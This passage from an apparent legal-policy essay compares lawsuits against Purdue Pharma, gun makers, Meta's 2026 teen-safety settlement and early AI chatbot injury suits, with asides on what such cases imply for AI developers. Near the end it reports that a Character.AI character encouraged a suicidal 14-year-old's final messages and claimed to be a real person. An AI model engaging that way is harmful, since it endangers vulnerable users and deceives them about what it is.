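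The plan took effect on May 1, 2026, and Purdue closed. The day before, the bankruptcy judge had approved a $125 million payment to Purdue from McKinsey, the consulting firm that had advised it on selling opioids (Wittenberg 2026, *Purdue's $125M McKinsey Deal Gets OK Ahead Of Ch. 11 Exit*). The family owes further installments through 2029 and beyond. In October, a judge refused to stop the sale of former Purdue head Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion to help fund the settlement (Colliander 2026, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*).

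Purdue's drugs, including its opioids, are now made by Knoa Pharma, a new company owned by a nonprofit foundation. Its surplus goes to the foundation and to governments for dealing with opioid harms. According to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma*, a court injunction forbids marketing opioids, lobbying, and basing anyone's pay on opioid sales. An independent monitor checks compliance. No tobacco company ever accepted terms like these, which address Purdue's reasons for overselling while leaving the drug available to patients in severe pain. The states could impose them because Purdue was bankrupt and its owners were leaving the business, whereas a solvent company would have fought much harder.

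Outside the courts, campaigners attacked the Sackler family's reputation. The Sacklers had given generously to museums and universities, many of which had put the family's name on their walls. The photographer Nan Goldin, who had been addicted to OxyContin, founded the group P.A.I.N. In March 2018 its members threw pill bottles into the pool in the Sackler Wing of New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. In 2019 the Metropolitan, the Guggenheim and London's Tate galleries said they would stop taking the family's money, and the Louvre removed the Sackler name. The Metropolitan did the same in 2021.

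The lawsuits helped this campaign. In early 2019, Massachusetts made public a complaint that quoted the family's internal emails, and journalists obtained a sealed deposition that Richard Sackler had given in the Kentucky case. The museums distanced themselves from the family within months. Still, Goldin had begun protesting before those documents came out, and courts had no say over whose name a museum displayed. The campaign could embarrass the Sacklers while the bankruptcy kept them out of court, but the museums had no power over Purdue's sales.

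### Prescriptions fell before the big suits

If lawsuits had restrained the industry, opioid prescribing should have fallen after they started. It roughly doubled between 2000 and 2010, while patients filed their 1,400 suits and Purdue pleaded guilty. The rate reached 81.2 prescriptions per 100 people in 2010, stayed near that level until about 2012, and had fallen to 70.6 by 2015. The average prescription also became smaller, going from 950 to 905 morphine milligram equivalents, a unit that allows for the different strengths of different opioids. Together these figures imply that the total amount prescribed per person fell by about 17 percent:

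1 − (70.6 × 905) ÷ (81.2 × 950) ≈ 0.17

The governments' suits began in 2014, so they can't have started this decline, but they may have added to it later. Opioid prescriptions dispensed by retail pharmacies fell 24 percent between 2015 and early 2019, while the companies were being sued in almost every state. But states were also limiting prescriptions and tracking patients who went from doctor to doctor, and in 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to prescribe opioids more cautiously.

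The earlier suits may have had a delayed effect. In 2010 Purdue began selling a version of OxyContin that was harder to crush, and Haffajee lists this among the voluntary steps she links directly or indirectly to litigation. Engstrom and Rabin consider the timing suspicious. Purdue could also obtain new patents on a new formula.

Deaths followed a different course. Just over 19,000 people died of overdoses involving prescription opioids in 2016, a number that had been fairly stable for five years. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly illicit fentanyl, reached almost 30,000 in 2017, about 22 times the 2002 figure. Total opioid deaths passed 80,000 in 2022, then fell steeply in 2024. Settlement money was reaching the states by then, but the illicit drug supply was also changing, and naloxone, which reverses overdoses, had become easier to get.

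Engstrom and Rabin cite evidence that the fall in prescribing helped cause the rise in heroin and fentanyl use, because people already addicted turned to the black market when pills became scarce. If so, a lawsuit that reduced the supply of pills could have increased deaths for a time, even while preventing new addictions, a problem that did not arise with cigarettes.

### Was it worth it?

Haffajee thinks opioid litigation did better than the tobacco, asbestos and lead paint suits. The companies were still selling the product, so courts and settlements could change their behavior, and governments got money they had to spend on the problem. She points to the bankruptcies of Purdue and of Insys, which made a fentanyl spray, as signs of deterrence. She doesn't claim the suits fully solved the problem. She also worries that they could discourage companies from supplying painkillers that patients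 need, although she had seen no evidence of shortages.

Terry expected much less. He argues that blaming drug companies encourages a simple story in which pills lead to heroin and then to death, when the real causes are poverty and other social conditions. He cites a study in which 79.5 percent of heroin users had previously used prescription opioids, but only 3.6 percent of prescription opioid users had moved on to heroin.

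Those two percentages are easier to reconcile than he suggests. If a million people misuse prescription opioids and 3.6 percent move on to heroin, that makes 36,000 heroin users, which is 79.5 percent of a total of about 45,000. A small risk to a very large number of people can account for most of the heroin problem, and the companies had worked hard to make that number large. OxyContin prescriptions for non-cancer pain rose from 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002. Terry is right that this doesn't explain why some towns suffered so much more than others, and the cases give governments no reason to investigate the difference.

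He also predicted that a settlement would contain little more than aspirations about how to spend the money. The 85 percent rule is firmer than that, at least as written. His doubts about deterrence were better founded. McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 over claims that it had failed to report suspicious sales, then $150 million in 2017 over almost identical claims. Purdue pleaded guilty to federal crimes for a second time in 2020, on charges that included paying kickbacks to doctors.

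## Firearms and the statute that stopped the lawsuits

New Orleans sued Smith & Wesson and other gun makers in October 1998, a few weeks before the cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement. Chicago sued two weeks later. According to The Nation magazine, 35 municipalities and the state of New York brought 24 suits against gun manufacturers and dealers. In 2005 Congress barred most suits of this kind.

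The cities copied the states' tobacco strategy of suing over the public's costs instead of one victim's injury. They wanted the industry to pay for police, ambulances, hospital care, courts and prisons, and they asked judges to make it change how it designed and sold guns. Tom Diaz of the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, told Salon (1999) that nobody regulated the health and safety of guns as products, so consumers could turn only to the courts. He added that guns would cost a lot more if their makers had to cover the medical bills.

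Cigarettes harm the people who use them as intended, but criminals caused much of the harm that cities sued gun companies over. The cities therefore had to show that the companies had contributed to it. Chicago and Cook County focused on distribution in their $433 million suit, which accused 38 manufacturers, distributors and dealers of flooding the city with guns they knew gangs would use (Los Angeles Times, *Chicago Sues Gun Makers and Sellers*).

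New Orleans and Miami's county government focused their lawsuits on gun design. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Gun Lawsuits*, they argued that manufacturers should have fitted trigger locks or "smart" devices that let only authorized users fire. FindLaw's *City Lawsuits Against Gun Industry Will Pressure Firearm Manufacturers* lists thirteen cities and counties that sued over missing safety features and warnings.

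The cities lost most of the early rulings. Smith & Wesson's *Form 10-KSB* (2002), its annual report, says that only one case against the company over criminal shootings had ever reached a jury. That jury cleared Smith & Wesson in 1999 but found three other defendants liable. New York's highest court then advised that gun makers had no duty to prevent criminals from misusing lawfully sold guns, and it rejected market-share liability, so those defendants were not liable either. By mid-2002 Bridgeport, Miami-Dade and Philadelphia had lost for good. But Ohio's supreme court had just revived Cincinnati's suit, and a group of California cities and counties had a trial date in 2003.

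### Smith & Wesson signs alone

Smith & Wesson, then the country's largest handgun maker, faced more than 30 suits by early 2000. The Clinton administration was threatening another on behalf of about 3,200 public housing authorities. The Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, which relies heavily on the memoir of the housing secretary, Andrew Cuomo, says his staff called five manufacturers. Only Ed Shultz, Smith & Wesson's chief executive, agreed to talk, on condition of secrecy. Glock's lawyer joined the talks in February and left in early March, doubting that smart guns were feasible. The government announced its deal with Smith & Wesson on March 17.

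HUD's official summary, *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*, lists deadlines for the new designs. Smith & Wesson had to supply an external lock with every gun within 60 days, make its handguns hard for a child under six to operate within 12 months, and add an internal lock within 24 months. It also had to spend 2 percent of its firearms revenue on smart-gun technology and use that technology in all new models within 36 months. Each handgun would carry a hidden second serial number in case a criminal filed off the first.

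The company also agreed to sell only through dealers who accepted a code of conduct. Dealers had to wait for a completed background check, however long it took, and could sell at a gun show only if every sale there required a check. They could not sell large-capacity magazines or semiautomatic assault weapons. Someone buying several handguns could take one home and collect the rest after 14 days. If police traced a disproportionate number of crime guns to a dealer, Smith & Wesson had to act, if necessary by cutting off supplies. A five-member commission could order it to do so, and manufacturers chose only one member.

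Smith & Wesson would match any stricter terms that other manufacturers accepted, provided that it and those manufacturers together had at least half of American handgun sales. HUD's summary lists no protection for the company if its competitors didn't join. The tobacco settlement had dealt with that problem by getting states to impose charges on manufacturers that didn't sign.

In return, the cities were supposed to drop Smith & Wesson from their suits. The government also offered it business. The next day, HUD (2000) announced that Cuomo would tell housing authorities to prefer gun makers that adopted the code.

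This was a small reward. In the year to April 2002, law enforcement bought about 15 percent of Smith & Wesson's handguns and American consumers about 65 percent. At those shares, losing 40 percent of its consumer sales would cut the company's total handgun sales by 26 percent. Law enforcement would have to buy almost three times as many handguns to make up the loss.

Many consumers did stop buying. NRA-ILA's *The Smith & Wesson Sellout* (2000), published by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm three days after the deal, argued that dealers, other manufacturers and law-abiding gun owners would bear most of the burden. The NRA also claimed the code would cover every gun in a dealer's store. Smith & Wesson replied that the code covered only its own products and that most of the agreement described what the company already did. Gun-control advocates then became angry too, and the Violence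 Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) called the settlement a sham.

A Smith & Wesson spokesman told the Associated Press that sales had fallen by roughly half (*Smith & Wesson bites the bullet*, 2001). The company laid off about 125 workers, and a competitor, Sturm, Ruger, overtook it in handgun sales. Its British owner, Tomkins, had paid more than $100 million for it in 1987. In May 2001 Tomkins sold it to Saf-T-Hammer, a start-up that made gun safety devices, for $15 million plus a $30 million note, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Start-Up Acquires Smith & Wesson* (2001).

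The boycott was not the only cause. Tomkins was selling off the whole division, according to its statement in The Auto Channel (2001), and the buyer took on about 20 pending suits. American handgun production had been falling since 1993. In January 2000, two months before the agreement, The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (2000) repeated a British newspaper report that Smith & Wesson was already for sale, possibly for more than $160 million. If that figure, which came from an unnamed source, was roughly right, the company lost most of its value within 16 months, a drop that the market's gradual decline does not easily explain.

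The agreement didn't end the lawsuits either. Cuomo recalled that fifteen cities had promised to drop their suits against the company. Smith & Wesson reported in 2002 that eleven cities and counties had signed, and that none of the nine with suits pending had dismissed it under the agreement. Boston dismissed the company under a separate settlement, which both sides later canceled when the city gave up its whole case. By then Smith & Wesson was arguing that the 2000 agreement wasn't binding, partly because it had received nothing in return. Bush administration officials told the company informally that they wouldn't enforce the agreement.

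No other manufacturer signed. Glock considered it for a few days and declined. According to Cuomo, the others preferred to wait for the 2000 election, because they expected George W. Bush to give them immunity if he won.

A company that accepts restraint alone can lose customers to competitors and still be sued by everyone who didn't sign the agreement. The opioid distributors' shared clearinghouse avoided the loss of customers because it bound all three distributors. Smith & Wesson is an extreme case, since many gun buyers were punishing it for making any deal. An AI developer that paused alone might not anger its customers in that way, but they could still leave for competitors that kept improving their models.

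The suits seem to have changed gun design very little. Smith & Wesson and seven other American manufacturers began supplying child locks voluntarily in 1997, before any city sued. Smith & Wesson was still working on a smart gun in 2002, but mostly with federal grants, and it had only a prototype.

### The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act

While the cities were suing, the industry and the NRA lobbied state legislatures for protection. By 2000, thirteen states had barred cities from suing the industry, and by 2002 about 28 had. Such laws ended the cases brought by Atlanta and New Orleans. Congress passed a national version, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, in October 2005.

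The Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), bars individuals and governments from suing gun manufacturers, sellers and trade associations over harm that results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. It covers claims for injunctions and abatement as well as damages, so a city can't get around it by asking only for safer sales practices. Courts had to dismiss pending suits immediately. The Act has six exceptions.

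| Suits the Act still allows | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Against someone convicted of supplying a gun for use in a crime | Only a person directly harmed can sue |
| Negligent entrustment (supplying a gun to someone likely to misuse it) or negligence per se (carelessness shown by breaking a safety law) | Only against sellers |
| Knowing violation of a law on selling or marketing guns | The violation must be a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a sufficiently direct one |
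| Breach of contract or warranty | Must concern the purchase of the gun |
| Defective design or manufacture | Not if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act |
| Enforcement of federal gun laws | Only the U.S. attorney general can sue |

The fifth exception allows a suit over a gun that goes off when dropped, but it doesn't cover a city's claim that a missing lock led to a murder. An earlier version of the bill would also have allowed suits over recklessness or gross negligence, but Congress left that provision out.

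The industry's main argument was that it should not have to pay for other people's crimes. Congress agreed in the Act's findings, calling it an abuse of the legal system to hold an industry liable for harm "solely caused by others." It also accused the cities of using judges to bypass legislatures and warned of what a "maverick" judge or jury might do. Senator Larry Craig, the sponsor, said the suits did nothing to reduce gun crime. NSSF's *Dispelling the Myths* (2021), a factsheet from the industry's trade association, stresses that companies that break the law can still be sued under the Act's exceptions.

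The cities argued that gun companies had made the crimes easier through careless sales and unsafe designs, so the harm was not caused solely by others. Senator Dianne Feinstein put the point in terms of ordinary tort law, under which a negligent company can be liable even if someone else is too.

She was right about the general rule, and the Act accepts it for gun shops. A shop that hands a gun to an obviously dangerous customer can still be sued for negligent entrustment. But Everytown Law's *VI. Negligent Entrustment Exception*, part of a manual for lawyers suing the industry, explains that a manufacturer generally can't be sued this way for continuing to supply a shop it knows to be careless. It's hard to see why the principle should apply only to shops. The industry's argument is much stronger for a manufacturer that chooses its dealers carefully.

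The two sides also disagreed about how much danger the gun industry was in. Opponents of the bill pointed out that only 57 of 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the industry, according to the Congressional Research Service. That count is a poor measure of the threat, since Chicago alone sought more than five times Smith & Wesson's annual sales, although from 38 defendants together. But judges had thrown out most of the city suits before Congress acted, as the Buffalo News reported in *Gun war fought in courts* (2005).

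One study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the Act increased handgun production and sales but had little effect on rifles and shotguns. If that is right, fear of liability had been limiting the supply of handguns even though the cities were losing in court.

### Suits that survived

Most later disputes concern the third exception, for companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. New York City and a group of California plaintiffs argued that nuisance statutes were such laws. Federal appeals courts rejected both arguments because a general statute could otherwise revive the suits Congress had meant to stop. An Indiana court disagreed and let the city of Gary continue its suit. Claims based on specific gun laws did better. A New York court allowed one that accused companies of knowingly permitting straw purchases, in which one person buys a gun for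 another who may not legally own it.

The best-known success came from the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Victims' families said that advertisements for the Bushmaster rifle used there had promoted it for waging war and so violated state law on unfair trade practices. As in the California lead paint case, the claim depended on how the company had advertised a lawful product. Connecticut's supreme court let the case proceed, reasoning that unfair trade practices laws are a traditional way to regulate the marketing of dangerous products. The families of nine victims settled for $73 million in 2022, so no jury decided whether the advertisements had influenced the killer.

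According to Everytown Law's *IV. Predicate Exception*, many states have since passed laws about the gun industry's conduct, and plaintiffs can use these laws to satisfy the third exception. A state that can't sue gun companies under its general nuisance law may therefore be able to sue them under a law written specifically for the industry.

Mexico tried to use the same exception in 2021, when it sued seven American manufacturers and a distributor over guns that reached its drug cartels, arguing that the companies had aided dealers' illegal sales to traffickers. An appeals court let the suit go ahead, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the Act barred it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the Court held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted those sales. The ruling makes it harder to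 bring a case like Chicago's, which also blamed manufacturers for where their guns ended up. But a plaintiff with evidence that a manufacturer deliberately helped particular dealers break the law could still sue, and the Court did not decide whether the newer state laws qualify under the exception.

A Senate discussion draft from June 2026, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act*, would widen the immunity and again require courts to dismiss pending suits.

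### Why gun makers got immunity

Like gun makers, other organized industries that feel threatened by lawsuits can ask legislators for protection, and there are proposals to limit AI liability. Efforts to get protection don't always succeed. Congress refused to shield cigarette companies from class actions, even in exchange for FDA regulation, and the Supreme Court rejected the Sacklers' protection from lawsuits. Gun makers got broader protection than the cigarette companies or the Sacklers sought, and gave up much less for it.

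Gun makers probably won immunity mainly because of their customers. Smokers and opioid patients had sued the companies that supplied them, whereas many gun owners opposed the suits and were organized enough to cripple a manufacturer that settled. The industry could also appeal to a constitutional right, which the first two findings in the Act invoke. Most of the gun suits also ended too early to expose anything like the tobacco documents, so legislators could more easily defend voting for immunity.

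The cities lost, and the law ended up less favorable to plaintiffs than it had been in 1998. Congress cited the cities' suits as a reason for the Act, which also barred negligence claims that individual victims might otherwise have brought against manufacturers.

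## Social media and Meta's 2026 settlement with the states

Social media companies had legal protection before their industry existed, while gun makers got federal immunity after cities sued them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. If a girl develops an eating disorder after Instagram shows her hundreds of posts about extreme dieting, her parents can't sue Meta, Instagram's owner, for publishing the posts, because other users wrote them.

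This protection covers a company only as a publisher of other people's content, a limit that the gun makers' immunity doesn't have. Families and state attorneys general sued over other things the companies had done. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay the states up to about $17 billion and to limit how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram.

### Suing over design and false claims

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) showed that plaintiffs could get past Section 230 by suing over an app's design. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and many users believed that Snap, the app's owner, would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. After a fatal crash, the parents of two of the victims sued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 didn't apply, because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a dangerous product, and Snap could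 have removed the filter without changing anything its users posted.

The same reasoning works easily for weak age checks or parental controls but less well for a recommendation algorithm, whose purpose is to choose which posts people see. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, California, allowed some design claims by families and rejected others. She held that Section 230 protected the endless feed, as well as the companies' failure to set default time limits and nighttime blocks, since setting those limits and blocks would mean publishing less of what users post. Meta later agreed to default time limits and nighttime blocks in the settlement, so the states obtained terms that this ruling would have made hard to win from a judge.

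Defenders of the platforms reasonably argue that a feed's design can't be separated from its content, because people wouldn't stay up scrolling through dull posts. But that argument doesn't extend to a company's own false statements, which Section 230 doesn't cover. The states accused Meta of violating consumer protection laws by lying about how safe its apps were. Smokers could still bring a similar claim after *Cipollone*. States have since brought claims of this kind against OpenAI.

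The states also sued under a federal law that restricts collecting data about children under 13. Meta bans children that young, but some register with false birth dates.

Meta tried to stop the states' trial by appealing on Section 230 grounds. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal and let the trial go ahead, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026).

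### What Meta's own research found

To prove deception, the states had to show that Meta knew its public statements were misleading. Some of the evidence came out before they sued. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and Congress. In one presentation, company researchers reported that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems.

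Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who worked on child safety, told a Senate committee in 2023 that about 13 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 in a survey said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Meta's public reports were much more reassuring because they instead measured how often users saw posts that broke the company's rules.

Both kinds of figure can be accurate. Suppose a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week and only 1 in 2,000 is harmful. If the harmful posts turn up at random, the chance of seeing at least one is

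1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.39

A company could truthfully report that 99.95 percent of what people see is harmless even if about four in ten teenagers see something harmful every week. The states' case depended on showing that Meta knew about this kind of gap and publicized only the favorable number.

Whistleblowers started the process, as they had with tobacco, but a leak contains only what one person could copy. After the states sued in 2023, they could ask for the rest through discovery, and they got much more material. EPIC, a privacy group that supported stronger terms, says the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications.

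### Verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood sued, saying the apps had addicted her and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent.

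Meta's share was only $4.2 million, but thousands of similar suits were pending, and a thousand verdicts of that size would cost it $4.2 billion. R.J. Reynolds had feared the same kind of multiplication. That figure probably overstates Meta's exposure, since other plaintiffs will have weaker evidence and juries may blame the plaintiffs' families or earlier troubles. Still, Meta lost the first of these personal injury cases to reach a jury, a much worse start than the cigarette companies had.

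The other verdict came in New Mexico, where the state accused Meta of misleading the public about child safety and exposing children to sexual exploitation. A jury set penalties of $375 million. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm to young people, which brought the total to nearly $1 billion.

New Mexico has about 2.1 million residents, so the award comes to roughly $450 per resident. If every state had won that much per resident, Meta would have owed about $150 billion. Other juries might have awarded less, and higher courts could reduce or reverse New Mexico's award, but Meta went into the next trial knowing that a small state had won this much.

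### Eight days in Oakland

That trial began on August 18 in Gonzalez Rogers's court. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented the case for a much larger group of states. Béjar testified that Meta's culture was obsessed with adding users. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), he also said internal studies showed that young people had harmful experiences far more often than Meta publicly admitted.

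On August 25 the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break," a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. They accused him of publicly promoting it although very few teenagers used it. The contrast between the promotion and the low use was useful evidence of deception, and the low use also showed why an optional safety tool may achieve little.

The two sides filed a settlement early the next morning, though Gonzalez Rogers had expected the trial to last into October. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, she said that a document arriving at 6 a.m. deserved a closer look. She suspended the trial and later that day entered the consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce as its own order.

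Meta denied the allegations, admitted no wrongdoing, and avoided at least another month of testimony about its internal documents. Vertinsky and Guttman worried about this kind of loss to the public record, although the states got more than money in exchange for settling.

### What Meta agreed to

The strictest terms depend on whether rival platforms accept similar ones. The table combines the state's summary in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) with Meta's own payment figures (Meta, 2026).

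| | Meta alone | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for under-18s | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Default night block for under-18s | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| What Meta pays | $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |
| What YouTube and TikTok pay | Nothing | About $5.3 billion each |

Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block. That makes these limits stronger than "Take a Break," because a teenager who does nothing stays within them. They will restrain fewer teenagers if many parents switch them off.

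Meta must also block notifications to teenagers at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes on posts, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Teenagers can choose a feed that doesn't use an algorithm to target them, but the personalized feed remains the default. These rules depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager, so within a year it must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a specified accuracy.

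A separate injunction forbids Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. If Meta exaggerates how well the time limits work, the states can ask the judge to enforce the injunction, which should be quicker than starting a new lawsuit.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years (Fortune, 2026). According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices choose the auditor together. The auditor can interview staff, take concerns directly to the states, and examine raw data, internal messages and systems. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding.

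Purdue's 2007 promises had no monitor like this. But the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents won't be able to judge the apps for themselves, complains Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit. Researchers also can't get the kind of archive from confidential audits that they got from the tobacco suits. According to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*, Meta says the deal will also set up a research foundation and that it will share data from consenting users. That data won't necessarily show what Meta's executives knew.

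### Is it $12 billion, $17 billion or $18 billion?

News reports gave different totals for the settlement, mostly because they counted different states and payments. California's announcement lists 51 attorneys general and a maximum of about $17 billion, which more exact reports put at $17.1 billion. Meta counted 52 attorneys general and $18 billion. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* says the larger figure apparently includes a big award for Texas, which is missing from California's list, as are Florida and New Mexico.

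Neither total is guaranteed in full. Meta must pay about 70 percent of its $18 billion, or $12.7 billion, regardless of what its rivals do. Bansal and Hendrix put the guaranteed part of the $17.1 billion at about $12 billion. California, for example, is guaranteed about $154 million a year, or $1.5 billion over the decade, and could receive up to $2.2 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

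### The fear of losing teenagers to TikTok

Like Smith & Wesson, Meta risked losing customers by accepting restrictions that its competitors did not. A teenager who reaches the two-hour limit on Instagram can switch to TikTok, in which case Meta loses advertising revenue and the teenager spends just as long on a phone.

Meta and the states agreed to start with looser limits and lower payments. The limits tighten and the payments rise only if the rest of the industry accepts equivalent rules, which rivals can do by settling with the states, becoming subject to a state or federal law with the same requirements, or complying voluntarily and verifiably. The tobacco settlement instead charged rivals that stayed out.

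Bansal and Hendrix say that Meta's rivals YouTube, TikTok and Snap must all be bound, but Meta mentions only YouTube and TikTok when it describes the payments. Meta says half of the extra $5.3 billion depends on a matching payment from YouTube and half on one from TikTok.

Other clauses protect Meta if the market changes. If a rival later gets better terms from a state for similar claims, that state must offer Meta the same terms. A new app can also undo the finding that the whole industry has adopted the rules if it has at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row. Otherwise, an unregulated newcomer might take Meta's teenage users while the older companies followed the rules.

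Meta published an open letter the same day urging YouTube and TikTok to join, even though it would have to pay more if they did. The extra $5.3 billion is about $530 million a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's annual profit at the current rate. That could be worth paying to put the same limits on its two biggest competitors for teenagers' time, a possible benefit that Swift and Dinzeo (2026) note in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*.

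The rivals have less reason to join. They may gain users while only Meta limits teenagers, and the better Meta's limits work, the more users they could gain. Joining would cost YouTube and TikTok about $5.3 billion each. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, says the deal offers Google and TikTok a way to avoid future suits by state attorneys general, but they may reject the price or the design changes. Gonzalez Rogers asked whether the extra payments would ever come due, since the rivals weren't part of the case. The lawyers answered that several states were already suing those companies or considering laws that would impose similar limits.

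The settlement therefore reduces what Meta loses by acting first, but it doesn't force other companies to follow. It gives the states a strong reason to pursue them. If YouTube and TikTok both join and pay in full, the states will collect about $5.3 billion from each of the three companies, or almost $16 billion more than they are guaranteed now. Unlike the tobacco payments, which depend on cigarette sales, these payments reward states for extending the restrictions to the whole industry.

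### Ten days of profit a year

Meta's payments of $17.1 billion over ten years average $1.71 billion a year. Its net profit in the quarter before the settlement was about $16 billion. At that rate, Meta earns a year's payment in roughly ten days and the full amount in a little more than one quarter. Purdue offended again after its 2007 penalty, which was far larger relative to its profits.

Unlike the tobacco payments, Meta's payments also can't reduce use by raising prices, because Instagram is free. The installments don't depend on how much time teenagers spend on the app. Any reduction in harm would have to come from the conduct terms and the programs that states fund with the money.

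Nora Freeman Engstrom, who with Rabin compared the tobacco and opioid suits, told NPR that the sum was "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow." She thought some of the design changes would have been hard to achieve through legislation. Courts had blocked, on free-speech grounds, several state laws on young people's use of social media, and a company that agrees to a restriction gives up that defense. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, says that by asking a judge to approve the terms, Meta admitted that law enforcers can regulate platform design. But a company can agree to terms that no court could have ordered, and YouTube and TikTok have not agreed to any.

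Some of this might have happened without the lawsuit. Meta introduced Teen Accounts, with automatic protections for young users, in 2024, though that was a year after the states sued, so the lawsuit may have prompted them. Australia's legislature, which doesn't face the same constitutional limits, went much further than the settlement by requiring the major platforms to keep out children under 16 from December 2025. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, credits both the evidence at trial and a pending California bill for Meta's decision to settle. The parental lock on time limits and the auditor's access to internal data are easier to credit to the litigation, since Meta agreed to them during a trial it risked losing.

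### What stays the same

The settlement lets Meta keep its product and business model. Teenagers can still use infinite scroll for two hours a day, and the algorithm still chooses what they see unless they turn it off. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that holding young people's attention is the business model, because Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. The time limits reduce how much attention Meta can sell, so the criticism is too sweeping, but they leave its methods for holding that attention largely intact.

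Adults can use the apps as before. The restrictions California lists concern young users and what Meta tells the public. None limits the company's research or the AI models it trains. Meta still faces claims by hundreds of school districts and individuals. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for many of the families, welcomed the settlement but said his clients would continue their cases, because accountability to the public doesn't compensate a family that has lost a child.

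New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the deal weaker than what his state had won. He is clearly right about the money, since $17.1 billion comes to about $60 for each resident of the states and territories on California's list, compared with $450 in New Mexico. But New Mexico's award could still shrink on appeal, while Meta can't appeal a settlement it agreed to.

Google, TikTok and Snap did not answer reporters on the day of the settlement. Meta's first payment was due by September 26, and California said Meta would make the main changes to its apps within months. Until its rivals are also bound, teenagers keep the two-hour limit, and the nightly block starts at midnight.

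## Injury suits over AI chatbots

Lawyers who had sued social media companies over the design of their apps soon used the same argument against chatbots. In October 2024, Matthew Bergman's Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group, filed what they call the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. They represented Megan Garcia, a Florida woman whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations on the app Character.AI.

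Chatbot companies have less protection than Meta had, because Section 230 covers content written by others and a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system. A commentator in *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) thinks a Section 230 defense is highly unlikely to succeed. The companies have instead argued that a chatbot isn't a product and that its words are protected speech.

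### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Setzer started using it in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters imitating people from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In his last messages, he asked one character what it would think if he came home to it right away, and it encouraged him to.

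Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, along with its two founders and Google. She argued that the app was defective, that the company had failed to warn parents, and that it had deceived users with characters who insisted they were real people. The companies replied that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. They also said that Character.AI was a service, so product liability law didn't apply.

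A federal judge in Orlando rejected most of these arguments in May 2025. The judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling only allowed her to try to prove them.

Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. One earlier court held that a video game wasn't a product when a mother blamed it for inspiring a player to stab her son. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida therefore treated the chatbot app as a product for claims arising from defects in its design, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions in its conversations. The alleged design defects included missing age checks, human mannerisms such as stuttering, and no way for users to exclude indecent content.

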